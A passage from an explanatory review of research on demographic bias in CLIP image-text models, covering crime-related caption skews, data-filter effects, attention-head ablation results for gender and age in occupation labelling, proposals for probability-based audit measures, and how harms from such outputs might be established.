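The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57 percent higher than in the dataset overall. The share of people labelled Black was 51 percent higher and the share labelled Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher, while the share labelled White was 22 percent lower. These figures make it plausible that the trained models associate race with "criminal", but the study did not establish how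 strongly the skew in the captioned images predicts that association.

Filtering may contribute to such associations. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), Ghate and colleagues report that across 131 CLIP models, the choice of training data and filter predicted bias better than architecture, dataset size or model size. Hong and colleagues' pass rates may help explain how a filter could have this effect, though they did not train models on their filtered data.

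### Removing attention heads

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) changed a model directly and tracked the effect on its labels. They used the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14, one of the models Birhane and colleagues audited. Its image encoder has 384 attention heads, each of which contributes to the image embedding. The researchers looked for heads whose contributions resembled the text embeddings for "man" or "woman" more than those for an occupation.

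They selected four heads and replaced each one's contribution with its average over all photographs. The model then sorted 25,416 photographs into 42 occupations. Accuracy rose slightly, from 64.30 to 64.72 percent. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the labels depend on gender on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average.

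The methods section describes this figure as an average over occupations with significant gender gaps, but that can't be right, because only two occupations had values above 0.30 and the fifth highest was 0.255. The overall figure probably comes from pooling all the photographs. In that case, part of it reflects the different occupations of the men and women pictured, so even a perfect classifier would score above zero.

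The results for doctors are easier to interpret. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of photographs.

| Doctors in the photographs | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 women | doctor | 24 | 53 |
| 179 women | nurse | 140 | 99 |
| 180 men | doctor | 67 | 69 |
| 180 men | nurse | 71 | 66 |

Among the women, 41 fewer photographs were labelled "nurse" and 29 more were labelled "doctor", so the other 12 went to different wrong occupations. One head in the last layer produced most of the change. But accuracy on photographs of nurses fell by 5.4 points, probably because the same heads had helped the model recognise nurses by their gender. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to locate bias, not to remove it.

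#### Would soft measures have shown more?

All these results come from counts of top labels. The counts are informative for doctors, since a change of 29 photographs is easy to see. But 99 women still had the label "nurse" after the change, and the counts don't show whether "doctor" had become a close second for them.

The limitation is more serious for age. Yasser and colleagues removed three heads they had linked to age and found almost no improvement. The largest age gap was among guards, where the model correctly labelled 89.3 percent of young people but only 44.8 percent of older ones. The test included only 29 older guards, so 44.8 percent is 13 people, and each person counts for 3.4 percentage points. After the heads were removed, the model still labelled 13 correctly. The researchers suggest that age bias is spread more widely through the model than gender bias.

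Average probabilities could help test this. If the mean probability of "guard" for the 29 people had risen by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the individual changes, the increase would be 2.7 times its standard error even if no label had changed. A change close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, would support the view that these three heads matter little. Readers can't distinguish the two cases without the probabilities.

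Log-odds would be more informative still, because the image embedding is a sum of contributions from the heads and other components. Apart from the rescaling to length one, replacing a head's contribution h with its average h̄ changes the log-odds of "doctor" against "nurse" on a photograph by

s (h̄ − h) · (t_doctor − t_nurse)

where s is the logit scale and t is the text embedding of each class. An auditor could calculate this for every photograph and compare the averages for men and women, which would reveal effects too small to change a label. The number of women actually labelled "doctor" would still have to come from the counts.

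### Effects on people

Corvi and colleagues argue that an output can itself reinforce a social hierarchy. On this view, a demeaning search result is a harm as soon as it appears. Most other claims of harm require evidence about what happens after the output, which these studies did not collect. Yasser and colleagues classified photographs from a test collection, not job applicants. Ghate and colleagues suggest that biased results may make users see their own prejudices as more acceptable, but their experiments did not involve users.

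With data filters, it can be unclear whether exclusion harms a group or helps it. Hong and colleagues argue that excluding a group's pictures may make later models work worse for that group. But exclusion also keeps people's photographs out of a dataset they never agreed to join. Taylor and colleagues warn that including more marginalised people in training data could increase the harms of image generators. So if a filter passes 25 percent of pictures of women and 28 percent of pictures of men, we can't tell from those rates which group is better off.

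To show that someone lost an opportunity, researchers would have to study decisions. For example, if a recruitment tool ranks profile photographs, they could randomly assign recruiters to the original ranking or to one that gives men and women equal exposure, then compare whom the recruiters contact.
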